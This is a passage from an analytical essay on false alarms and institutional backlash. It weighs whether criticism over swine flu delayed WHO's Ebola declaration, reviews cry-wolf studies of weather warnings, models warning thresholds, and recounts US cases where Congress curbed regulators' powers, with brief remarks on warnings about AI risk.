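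The most authoritative statement of the link came in July 2015 from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, outside experts whom Chan had appointed at the request of WHO's Executive Board. The panel called the delay unjustifiable and grouped its causes under five headings, including weak health systems in the affected countries and other governments' failure to heed warnings. Under the heading on WHO's own dilemmas, it listed four causes: the earlier criticism over swine flu, concerns about challenging governments, worries about trade, and poor data.

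The panel had met senior WHO staff, so it may have heard this from people who took part in the decision. But it cited no document or witness, and did not say how much any cause had mattered. It also wrote that critics had attacked WHO for declaring a PHEIC, when their main target had been Phase 6. Officials criticized for one kind of alarm may hesitate over another, so this error does not disprove the link, but it suggests that the panel had not examined the link very closely.

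A later, less careful paper, *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* (Southall, DeYoung and Harris, 2017), says that the overreaction to swine flu sped up WHO's retreat from practical disease control, and that this retreat led to the hesitation over Ebola. It cites Kekulé for the first claim. Kekulé mentioned the accusations of alarmism just before describing how Chan broke up WHO's epidemic response unit, but he traced that policy to 2006, three years before swine flu, and did not say that the accusations hastened it.

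All of this evidence was given in hindsight, as was Chan's denial, which she had an obvious interest in making. None of these writers cites anything from the spring or summer of 2014 in which a WHO official gave the swine flu criticism as a reason to wait.

### What officials wrote in June 2014

The best evidence from the time is a set of internal emails and memos that the Associated Press obtained. CBS News carried the AP's account in March 2015 as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for epidemic diseases, replied to the proposal for a PHEIC that a declaration would not help control the outbreak and might harm the countries involved. She preferred "other diplomatic means for now".

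On 10 June, Briand, Fukuda and others warned Chan in a memo that Ebola might soon reach Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. But they added that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". The documents also recorded concern about the countries' economies and about the October pilgrimage to Mecca, which Saudi Arabia might have closed to travellers from Guinea.

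The published reasons do not include fear of another swine flu scandal. That omission is some evidence against the link, but not conclusive. The Associated Press posted only six of the documents, according to CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. An official afraid of looking alarmist also has a motive to record a more respectable reason, such as concern for Guinea's economy. In April a WHO spokesman had asked on Twitter whether people wanted to disrupt a region's economic life over 130 suspected and confirmed cases. The 2010 critics might have asked the same question, but so might anyone worried about trade.

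WHO's response to Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a dangerous lung infection that appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012, helps to separate the two fears. WHO called an Emergency Committee on MERS in July 2013, well before the disease had become a global crisis. Fukuda said at the time, as MDedge reported, that after SARS and swine flu WHO did not want to wait until it was in the middle of an emergency. This is the only known statement from before Ebola about what WHO learned from swine flu, and it suggests that the lesson was to act earlier.

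WHO's *MERS-CoV IHR Emergency Committee* records that the committee met ten times in two years and never found that MERS qualified as a PHEIC. The meetings let WHO draw attention to the disease without declaring an emergency that might later look needless. Fidler (2015), in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, asks why Chan did not convene a committee for Ebola before August, and complains that the panel never found out.

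If WHO officials had mainly feared a second false alarm, they should have welcomed a committee meeting, because it would have committed them to nothing and let outside experts share the blame for whatever followed. Fear of angering Guinea would have been a reason to avoid even the meeting, and the June memo warned Chan about that danger. This is the clearest sign that WHO worried more about the affected governments than about its critics in Europe.

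WHO denied that politics had mattered. CTV News reported that a spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, blamed a misreading of the leaked documents. In its internal talking points, WHO instead explained that people crossed the borders between the three countries so freely that it wanted to see whether anywhere else was at risk before declaring an emergency. Staff had drafted those points only recently, but the idea dated back at least to June, when Fukuda described the outbreak to Chan as a "sub-regional" problem. The denial about politics is much harder to believe than the border explanation, because the same officials had warned Chan how governments would react.

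WHO officials had learned to fear governments' reactions long before 2009. In 1970 member states condemned the Director-General for announcing a cholera outbreak that Guinea had not officially reported. In 2003 WHO won wide praise for its aggressive response to SARS, a deadly lung disease that had spread from China. But when governments gave it formal emergency powers two years later, they required the Director-General to consult a committee before using them. Chan herself had a history of caution, and in 2004 Hong Kong's legislature criticised her for not having pressed China harder for information about SARS when she was a health official in the city.

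Both outbreaks were real, but governments had still punished or restrained WHO for raising the alarm, because even a correct alarm can make a country lose trade and visitors. The fear of such losses was reasonable in 2014 too. After Chan declared the PHEIC, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions beyond what WHO had advised, which made it harder to get staff and supplies into the region.

### Why other experts also misjudged Ebola

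In the spring, most experts whom nobody had criticised over swine flu saw the danger of Ebola no sooner than WHO did. They should have seen it sooner if the criticism had made WHO unusually timid. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, reports that a haemorrhagic fever specialist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came home from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. That month David Heymann, who had worked on several earlier outbreaks, told a London meeting that with proper hygiene the virus was too deadly to keep spreading. Officials from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that later criticised WHO most sharply, joined WHO in assuring a doctor in Sierra Leone that Ebola did not cause large urban outbreaks.

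Honigsbaum, a historian of medicine, thinks they made this mistake because Ebola's reputation had changed. In the 1990s American officials feared it as a possible biological weapon. By 2014 specialists saw it as a rare disease of remote forests that stopped spreading once doctors isolated the patients. About two dozen outbreaks over nearly 40 years had infected some 2,200 people. Chan gave much the same explanation in December 2014, when she told the BBC, as Rappler reported, that everyone had been slow to see what "an old disease" would do in a new setting.

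A false belief about Ebola could explain why WHO's leaders missed the danger. This explanation fits March to May well, and much of the evidence dates from those months. It fits the summer less well, because by then they were predicting in their own memo that the virus would reach three more countries. By June the outbreak was the largest ever recorded, and MSF soon warned that it was out of control. On 9 July the American disease control agency activated its emergency operations centre, a month before WHO's declaration.

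Honigsbaum also describes how WHO adopted a grading system for emergencies after 2009, partly to make its decisions more transparent and avoid new accusations about conflicts of interest. He argues that such procedures made Ebola a lower priority. If he is right, the backlash slowed WHO through these procedures, regardless of how its officials felt about the criticism.

But the grades and the PHEIC were separate procedures, and WHO raised Ebola to the highest internal grade in late July without waiting for a declaration. The rule that most clearly favoured influenza also predated swine flu. Since 2005 the International Health Regulations had required countries to report every human case of a new influenza strain, while an Ebola outbreak first had to meet criteria for seriousness and likely spread. The new grading system may have reassured officials that their response was already proportionate,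 but it didn't stop Chan from calling a committee.

Abeysinghe's *Action and Inaction*, which compares the two responses, gives more weight to those older rules. Governments wrote them with SARS in mind, so they suited a new airborne virus. Swine flu immediately fit that description, but Ebola had been known since 1976 and spread only by close contact. On this account, WHO would have been quick in 2009 and slow in 2014 even if nobody had criticized it in between.

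Polio complicates both explanations. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* (Soghaier, Saeed and Zaman, 2015) discusses the polio emergency that Chan declared in May 2014, during the Ebola delay. Polio was neither new nor airborne, so a disease did not have to be new to be declared an emergency. Chan was also evidently willing to declare one less than four years after the swine flu emergency had ended. But the polio decision was easier, because governments had spent decades trying to eradicate the disease and few people would have accused WHO of inventing the threat.

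### Budget cuts and unfinished reforms

WHO had fewer people to deal with Ebola than it would have had a few years earlier. Its income fell after the 2008 financial crisis, its outbreak department shrank by about 20 percent in 2013, and governments cut its 2014–15 budget for outbreaks and crises by about half. At a meeting in Geneva on 2 June 2014, two days before the proposal for a PHEIC arrived, a WHO scientist warned that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks".

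The cuts help explain why WHO had poor information and struggled to control the disease, but they explain much less about the declaration, which required only a decision and a conference call. In 2009 the Emergency Committee met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

The unfinished reforms could also explain only part of the delay. The Ebola panel thought the world would have been far better prepared if governments had carried out the recommendations of Fineberg's 2011 review, which included a reserve workforce and an emergency fund. Governments had created neither. By November 2014, only 64 countries reported having the disease surveillance and response capacities that the regulations required. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not answered. With a fund and a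 workforce ready, WHO could have done more in June, and officials might have thought a declaration more useful. But nothing in the 2011 recommendations would have made Guinea's government less hostile to a declaration.

The reforms could still matter to the argument about backlash if the swine flu affair had turned governments against paying for WHO. That would have weakened the Ebola response by limiting WHO's funding, even if no official became more timid. But the affair is unlikely to be the main cause, because governments had frozen their compulsory contributions long before 2009, and proposals for reforming WHO went back at least to the mid-1990s. In May 2015, when WHO was widely criticized for doing too little about Ebola, its member states still would not raise those contributions by 5 percent. They seem to have been unwilling to pay more even when the criticism was that WHO had underreacted.

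### Emergency decisions after Ebola

WHO's decisions from 2013 to 2024 do not follow the pattern we would expect if the criticism of 2010 had a lasting effect. WHO would have been slow to declare emergencies for some years, then quicker as the memory of the criticism faded or as people began to criticize it for slowness instead.

| Threat | First committee meeting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MERS | July 2013 | No PHEIC after ten meetings |
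| Polio | April 2014 | PHEIC in May 2014 |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | PHEIC after the first meeting, about 20 weeks after WHO learned of the outbreak |
| Zika and birth defects | February 2016 | PHEIC the same day |
| Yellow fever | May 2016 | No PHEIC |
| Ebola, Congo | October 2018 | PHEIC in July 2019, after the committee had declined three times |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | PHEIC eight days after the first meeting began |
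| Mpox | June 2022 | PHEIC in July 2022, without the committee's agreement |
| Mpox, a new strain | August 2024 | PHEIC the same day |

Zika looks like a reversal of the delay over Ebola. The virus usually causes a mild illness, but doctors in Brazil suspected that it was also causing babies to be born with abnormally small heads. Chan, who had recently been criticized for declaring the Ebola emergency late, declared one for Zika before scientists had proved the connection. A few months later, however, a committee decided that a large outbreak of yellow fever in Angola and Congo was not a PHEIC, so WHO had not simply become more willing to declare emergencies.

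The response in Congo is harder to explain as a reaction to the most recent criticism. By the time Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, declared an emergency there in July 2019, the outbreak had caused more than 2,500 cases and over 1,600 deaths, both higher than the West African figures on the day of Chan's declaration. The swine flu affair was nine years old, and the criticism everyone remembered was that WHO had been too slow. Yet committee members had been reluctant because, as Briand had argued in 2014, a declaration might lead other countries to restrict travel and trade while adding little help. They had a better case than Briand, since WHO was already deeply involved in Congo and had an effective vaccine, but no recent false alarm explains why they made the same argument.

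The hesitation over COVID-19 was short. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by a committee member, recounts that the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 without recommending a declaration, then recommended one on 30 January. In 2022 Tedros declared mpox an emergency although most of the emergency committee's members were against it. The disease had by then spread to some 75 countries but had killed only five people. If Tedros had been chiefly afraid of another swine flu affair, he would hardly have overruled the experts in this case.

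The two longest waits for a declaration were both for Ebola outbreaks in poor African countries that had a great deal to lose from closed borders. WHO decided quickly on mpox in 2024, also in Africa, but the African Union's health agency had declared a continental emergency the day before. WHO could then act with little risk that African governments would see it as hostile.

Nine decisions about seven diseases are not enough to measure the effect of the 2010 criticism, because the diseases differed in almost every relevant way, the committees had different members, and WHO changed its leader in 2017. But the order of the decisions is evidence against the idea that one backlash made WHO cautious for years. Whether a declaration would hurt the affected country seems to predict delay better than whether critics had last accused WHO of acting too fast or too slowly.

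### How much the criticism can explain

The criticism probably explains little or none of the delay before June 2014. Experts who had not faced such criticism made the same misjudgement in those months, and unreliable figures from Guinea and Sierra Leone contributed to it. The criticism may have played a part in the 65-day delay between the proposal from Africa and the declaration. There is written evidence that officials feared angering governments and damaging economies during that time, but only later testimony that they also feared being called alarmist.

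Even if the Council of Europe had never held its inquiry, Briand and Fukuda would still have expected Guinea to object, and would probably have given Chan the same advice. The criticism may have made that advice easier to accept, and it could have added days or even a few weeks to the delay. It is a plausible contributing cause, but nobody has shown that it was a necessary one, so the Ebola case is far from proof that false alarms lead to missed disasters.

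Declaring the emergency a few weeks earlier would have mattered, because the epidemic was growing fast in the summer of 2014. By April 2016 it had infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,300. But an earlier declaration would not have saved lives by itself. Foreign governments announced large-scale help only in mid-September, more than a month after the PHEIC declaration, so they were responsible for part of the delay.

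The main gap in the record is Chan's reasoning between 10 June, when she received the memo, and late July. Her replies, the minutes of her meetings with senior staff, and earlier drafts of the memo, with comments, would show whether anyone brought up 2009 and what they concluded from it. The panel's interview notes would show whether its line about swine flu came from a participant or from the press. The equivalent papers on MERS and polio would be nearly as useful, because they would show whether officials asked for stronger evidence before raising an alarm over Ebola than over other diseases in the same years. If they asked for stronger evidence only where a government was likely to object, the swine flu criticism had little to do with the delay.

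## Do people heed warnings less after false alarms?

WHO has declared too few emergencies for anyone to measure how one false alarm affects the next decision. Weather forecasters issue far more warnings, and many of them are false, so researchers can compare people who have lived through many false alarms with those who have lived through few. Their results differ, partly because they measured different things.

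### Tornado warnings and deaths

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms. This share, called the false alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other factors such as tornado strength and how early the warnings came. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between places, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

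This is the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm, because a death count doesn't depend on people reporting their own behaviour honestly. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may be dangerous for other reasons, such as a lack of sturdy buildings, and Simmons and Sutter could adjust only for the reasons they measured. The false-alarm ratio also depends on how many people are around to see a tornado, since a warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado is confirmed.

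Simmons and Sutter also concluded that the Weather Service could not have reduced casualties by changing its warning threshold to accept more false alarms and fewer misses, or the reverse. But they estimate that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio over those years cut deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

### What people say they did

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked what each person had done and compared the answers with the county's false alarm ratio over about three years. Each additional percentage point in the ratio was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 5 percent lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

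The paper advises caution about its findings, with good reason. Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to survey took part, and 31 percent of participants were over 65, more than twice the share in the counties surveyed. Everyone in a county also has the same false alarm ratio, so on this question the study compares 17 counties rather than 804 independent cases.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual share of tornado warnings that were false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported acting on a tornado alert. The finding comes from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016.

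The similarity of their counties may explain only some of the conflict. The average false alarm ratio was 87 to 88 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. If the earlier estimate were right, a ratio 15 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the 2016 surveys, would cut the odds of acting by about a quarter. A rough calculation from the significance levels Lim and colleagues published suggests that their data are consistent with a cut of about a tenth at most. The true effect on behaviour is therefore probably smaller than the telephone survey suggests, at least in the Southeast.

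### Actual and perceived false alarms

People are bad at judging how often warnings are false. In the 2016 surveys they guessed 39 percent on average, less than half the actual ratio, and their guesses did not correlate with the record in their own county. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. Most of them had just lived through a tornado nearby, which may have made the warnings seem more accurate. The Weather Service also has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was false.

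This makes the link between actual false alarms and behaviour harder to explain. People may become slower to respond without keeping count of false alarms, or they may copy neighbours who have stopped responding. The false alarm ratio may also reflect some other feature of a place that affects how people there respond. Nobody has shown which of these explanations is right.

Studies disagree on whether people who perceive more false alarms are less likely to act on warnings. Trainor and colleagues found no link. Lim and colleagues found that the odds of acting rose by nearly 1 percent for each one-point increase in how common people thought false alarms were. Jauernic and van den Broeke surveyed 640 undergraduates in 2017 and found that the odds fell by about the same amount, according to *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022).

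Attention probably explains the strange result from the Southeast. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also be quicker to take shelter. The same surveys offer some support for this. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to act, and how accurate they thought alerts were was almost unrelated to how many false alarms they thought there had been.

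People also mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, including a few who spoke of lies. If a survey asks how many false alarms people have had, these two groups will count different things. The second group's definition is closer to an accusation, a reaction that could lead to backlash.

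People's predictions of how they will respond next time are even weaker evidence. In the 2016 surveys, 58 percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44 percent agreed that it would make them more critical, so some must have agreed with both.

### Two hurricanes and a dam siren

In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, within a few months, but both made landfall in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes a study by Dow and Susan Cutter in which interviewers outside shops questioned 271 residents of two resort towns less than two weeks after Fran.

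Forty-two percent had left for Hurricane Bertha and 60 percent for Hurricane Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase does not show that the false alarm for Bertha was harmless. Even more people might have left for Fran without it. Three-quarters made the same choice both times. The reasons people gave are better evidence of the false alarm's effect. Among the 21 percent who said they would not leave for another hurricane, only a few blamed earlier false alarms, and 81 percent had stayed for both storms. Most of them seem to have distrusted evacuation before any false alarm.

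Dow also reported that officials had lost significant credibility. Residents relied more on the Weather Channel than on the governor's office, and of those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2 percent mentioned official orders. The evidence for a loss is thin, because nobody had interviewed these residents before Bertha and their views on which sources were reliable changed little between the storms. But a loss of credibility could hurt officials who need a legislature's support, even if the public kept taking precautions.

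Repeated false alarms from a single source may weaken people's response to warnings more than one hurricane that misses them. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports on Carnation, a town in Washington State where a dam alarm has repeatedly sounded by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is only an anecdote, but the danger is plausible, since checking could use up the time needed to escape.

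### Experiments with road salt and drivers

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that differs between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 percent. A computer recommended salting when the chance of a freeze reached a set threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent for different groups of students.

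False alarms reduced compliance. Students followed the most cautious advice, 68 percent of which was false alarms, less than advice with a threshold of a 20 or 30 percent chance of a freeze. But raising the threshold from the correct 20 percent to 30 percent did not significantly improve trust, compliance or decision quality. Compliance fell again at 40 percent, where the advice missed many freezes.

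Adding the probability of a freeze to the advice worked better. At the 20 percent threshold, students who received only advice made the recommended choice 11 percent more often than students who received none. Students who also saw the probability made that choice 20 percent more often than those without advice, and they made better decisions. The experiment tested a narrow range of advice, since even the least cautious version was wrong 53 percent of the time, and the students risked only a few dollars. Still, the result suggests that an institution worried about its credibility should try stating probabilities before it cuts back on warnings.

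Explaining a false alarm afterwards may help too. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, says that people usually keep responding to warnings if they understand why an alarm was false, though it gives no figures.

Studies of drivers have tested behaviour rather than opinions. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received three warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. At the third warning, drivers whose first two had been true moved over faster than those who had received any false alarms. Drivers who had received two false alarms were no slower than those who had received one. If that holds elsewhere, most of the drop in response comes from the first false alarm. Driving studies also conflict, however. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that some simulator experiments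 found lower compliance with systems prone to false alarms, while others found similar compliance regardless of the false alarm rate.

### How much higher should the threshold be?

The rule for a single alarm was to act when the probability of disaster, p, exceeds the cost of responding divided by the loss, C/L. If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1 percent. Suppose that a false alarm also makes the next response 10 percentage points less effective, and that a real event follows with a probability of 10 percent. The false alarm then adds an expected future loss, K:

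K = 0.10 × 0.10 × 100 = 1

Acting costs C whatever happens, plus K if the threat proves to be absent, which has a probability of 1 − p. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × L > C + (1 − p) × K

which rearranges to

p > (C + K) / (L + K) = 2 / 101, or about 2 percent.

The threshold has doubled, but it is still low. Other assumptions give different answers, with C still at 1 and L at 100:

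| Change in the next response after a false alarm | Chance that a real event follows | Added cost, K | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Any | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 point less effective | 10% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 points less effective | 10% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 points less effective | 50% | 5 | 5.7% |
| 50 points less effective | 10% | 5 | 5.7% |
| 50 points less effective | 50% | 25 | 20.8% |
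| 5 points more effective | 10% | −0.5 | 0.5% |

The last row covers people who treat a false alarm as practice. If the damage lasts, K has to include every later event that the damage affects. For example, if a loss of 10 points lasts through five periods, each with a 10 percent chance of a real event, K is 5 and the threshold is 5.7 percent.

The tornado surveys suggest that 10 points is too high for one routine false alarm. In a county where seven of ten warnings have been false, one more false alarm raises the ratio from 70 to about 73 percent. If 70 percent of residents would otherwise have acted on the next warning, Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that about 69 percent now will. A loss of about 1 point hardly changes the threshold.

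Under this formula, the size of a disaster cannot offset the harm from lost responsiveness if the next disaster would be just as large. Those who favour early triggers often argue that an enormous loss justifies acting on a tiny suspicion. This holds for a single alarm. If L rises from 100 to 10,000 while C stays at 1, the single-alarm threshold falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. But K rises to 100 because the later disaster is larger too, so the threshold for repeated alarms is still 1 percent.

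Even if the response is free, the threshold stays above zero. With C at zero and the other original figures unchanged, it is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Sawada and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of 1,000 years of floods, in which trust rose after correct warnings and fell after false alarms and misses. Even when responding cost nothing, forecasters did better by avoiding some false alarms, which carried an "implicit cost" in lost trust. In practice, a response that costs people nothing is unlikely to anger them, so K should usually be small when C is small, and the threshold can stay low.

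Roulston and Smith started from the same 1 percent threshold but reached about 30 percent because they assumed a stronger reaction to false alarms. In their model, people judge the whole warning system by how low its threshold is. At the level of intolerance that produced the 30 percent figure, only about 40 percent of people comply when the threshold is 1 percent, compared with about 79 percent when it is 30 percent. The higher threshold cuts total losses by more than half if forecasters are often confident. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces losses by less than 5 percent because hardly any warnings remain.

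AI developers are probably closer to that second case, since their tests seldom give firm evidence that a model is dangerous. If so, they would gain little credibility by waiting for firmer evidence, and would do better to improve the tests. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, reach a similar conclusion from a game between an authority that orders evacuations and a person who decides whether to obey. In their model, more accurate detection prevents large losses, and announcing drills in advance also helps, presumably because people then don't mistake a drill for a false alarm.

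### From households to ministers and companies

The findings on tornadoes and drivers probably apply best to people who see many small alarms, such as customers whose requests a filter blocks or engineers who check automated alerts. They respond often and with little effort, and one more false alarm barely changes their experience.

A minister or company board member may see only two or three major alarms in a career, so one false alarm could be half of their experience with such warnings. A single false alarm could then reduce the effectiveness of later warnings by much more than 1 point, but no study here measured this.

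The burden of taking precautions also differs. When a tornado warning turned out to be false, the people Lim and colleagues surveyed reported much more relief and gratitude than they had felt under the warning, and no more anger. They had lost little by taking precautions, so we can infer little from their reaction about how a parliament will react when an expensive precaution looks unnecessary.

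Unlike a family hearing a siren, ministers can ask how likely the danger is, hear why an earlier alarm was wrong, and have someone record the reasons for a decision. If probabilities helped students decide whether to salt roads, they might help a cabinet too, though ministers also have careers to protect.

Trust lost to false alarms may be harder to regain when the events are rare. People in tornado country sometimes see a warning come true, which can restore their confidence. In Sawada and colleagues' simulation, trust mattered more where high defences made floods rare, because people had fewer memories of flooding to prompt them and forecasters had fewer chances to be right. The simulation used assumed rather than measured rates for how quickly trust rose and fell, so this is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a finding. It would apply strongly to AI catastrophes, which nobody has experienced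 and which successful safeguards would prevent.

Volcanoes are a closer comparison to AI risk than tornadoes, because evacuations are rare, expensive and ordered by officials. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, which people later judged justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn before deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. These few chosen examples do not show how the public usually reacts, but they illustrate that failing to warn can damage trust too. In a 2015 survey by Ripberger and colleagues, people who thought the Weather Service missed tornadoes trusted it less, as did people who thought it raised false alarms.

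The formula can include this by adding the future harm from a miss to L. If a miss made the next response 50 points less effective, and the chance of a real event following were again 10 percent, the threshold would fall only from 1.98 to 1.89 percent. Lost trust after a miss is therefore a weak reason to trigger earlier, compared with the disaster itself.

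## When lawmakers cut a regulator's powers after an unpopular action

American lawmakers have removed regulators' legal powers several times since the 1970s, often when the regulators were right about the danger. A regulator cannot use a power it has lost, whereas people who have lost some trust in warnings can still respond to the next one.

### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s most American drivers did not wear seat belts. Cars had reminder systems, but drivers got around them by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004). From August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, required all new cars to have an ignition interlock. The engine would start only if the driver was in the seat and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches.

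Drivers had to deal with the interlock every time they used the car, and they hated it. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who co-wrote a history of car safety regulation, said that Congress received more letters about it than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported that the House of Representatives had overwhelmingly passed a bill to ban the interlock. President Ford signed the ban into law in October 1974 as part of a wider safety act. In *Statement by the President* (1974), Ford called the act a renewal of the national commitment to highway safety and noted that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before.

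The new law barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way of meeting its standards. It also barred the agency from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Congress did not relax these limits until October 2012, 38 years later, according to notes to the U.S. Code. NHTSA may now require longer buzzers and accept interlocks, but it still may not require interlocks.

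The danger remained after the regulator lost this power. A columnist for The Detroit Bureau, a car industry news site, estimated that there were about 175,000 unnecessary deaths over the following 35 years, or 5,000 a year. This is a guess, and probably a high one, because some drivers would have disconnected the device. States also found another way to get people to wear belts, by making it compulsory. New York did so first, in 1984, and nearly all the others followed.

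### Two false alarms: swine flu in 1976 and saccharin in 1977

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught an influenza virus similar to the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), later wrote with his colleague Donald Millar that blood tests suggested the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers (*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, 2006). In March, Sencer proposed vaccinating every American and asking Congress for $134 million, according to a National Academies chronology.

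The pandemic never came. The government had vaccinated 45 million people when it stopped the programme on 16 December, and the history writer Christopher Klein notes that nobody had reported a swine flu case outside the Fort Dix cluster. By then dozens of recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Investigators later found about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, according to *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*.

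Sencer lost his job, and the next health secretary commissioned the critical study that Harvey Fineberg co-wrote for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978). But Congress did not take away the government's power to buy vaccine or offer it to the public, and in 2009 the government ordered swine flu vaccine within weeks of finding the new virus. The affair instead damaged public confidence, and in 2009 federal officials had to reassure people that the new vaccine would not repeat the harm of 1976. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* suggests it may have weakened the government's response to AIDS a few years later. That is possible, but prejudice against the gay men and drug users who were dying is a more obvious explanation.

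Congress did remove a power from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the saccharin case. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener after a Canadian study found that it caused cancer in rats. The agency was following the Delaney clause, a provision of food law under which no additive can count as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The clause was an if-then commitment that left no room for judgement about the dose. Opponents pointed out that the rats had eaten the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day. FDA officials answered that the law gave them no choice, according to American Heritage.

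Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had banned its main rival, cyclamate, in 1969. In April the agency offered to allow saccharin as a tablet or powder but not in prepared food and drink. Congress was not satisfied and passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which stopped the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months, ordered more research and required a warning label. Congress extended the moratorium in 1980 and several times afterwards. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. In December 2000 Congress removed the warning label, after a federal toxicology programme took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, as Food Engineering reported.

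The alarm was false, so the moratorium left no hazard unaddressed. It was also narrow, since the Delaney clause still applied to other additives. The historian Alan Marcus, in *Sweets for the Sweet* (2011), calls the process "decidedly antibureaucratic and ultimately democratic". The case is a very strong example for those who see backlash as a correction. Congress could not have known in 1977 that saccharin was safe, but a warning and further research were a sensible response to weak evidence about a product that many people wanted. The FDA might have avoided the dispute if the trigger for a ban had taken account of the dose.

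### Advertising to children

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that commercials are trying to sell them something. For children aged about eight to eleven, it would have banned advertisements for very sugary products that could damage their teeth. Tracy Westen, who ran the proceeding, writes in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that it later came to be known as the most radical initiative any agency had ever conceived.

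Broadcasters, advertisers, food companies and toy makers stood to lose a lot of money. The proposal's legal basis was also weak, because the FTC relied mainly on the argument that such advertising was "unfair". Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, pointed out that this standard had few precedents, while the rule against deceptive advertising was well established and had clearer limits.

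Congress refused to approve the FTC's budget and then, in May 1980, passed an act that curbed the agency's powers. The act bars the FTC from making any rule in the 1978 proceeding, or in "any substantially similar proceeding", on the ground that advertising to children is unfair. This provision is still in the U.S. Code 46 years later, though it does not prevent the FTC from acting against deceptive advertising.

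The children's television proposal was only one of several grievances. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, describes a "major backlash movement" by many industries the agency had been investigating. The industries focused on the bill that authorised the agency's funding. Congress also cut the FTC's authority over funeral homes, insurance, product standards and trademarks that had become everyday words. Some of these industries would have wanted relief even without the children's television proposal.

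Some parts of the act were reasonable corrections. In his signing statement, *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, Carter (1980) welcomed requirements that FTC rules rest on sound economic analysis and use the least burdensome method. He objected to a section that let Congress veto the agency's rules. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in 1983.

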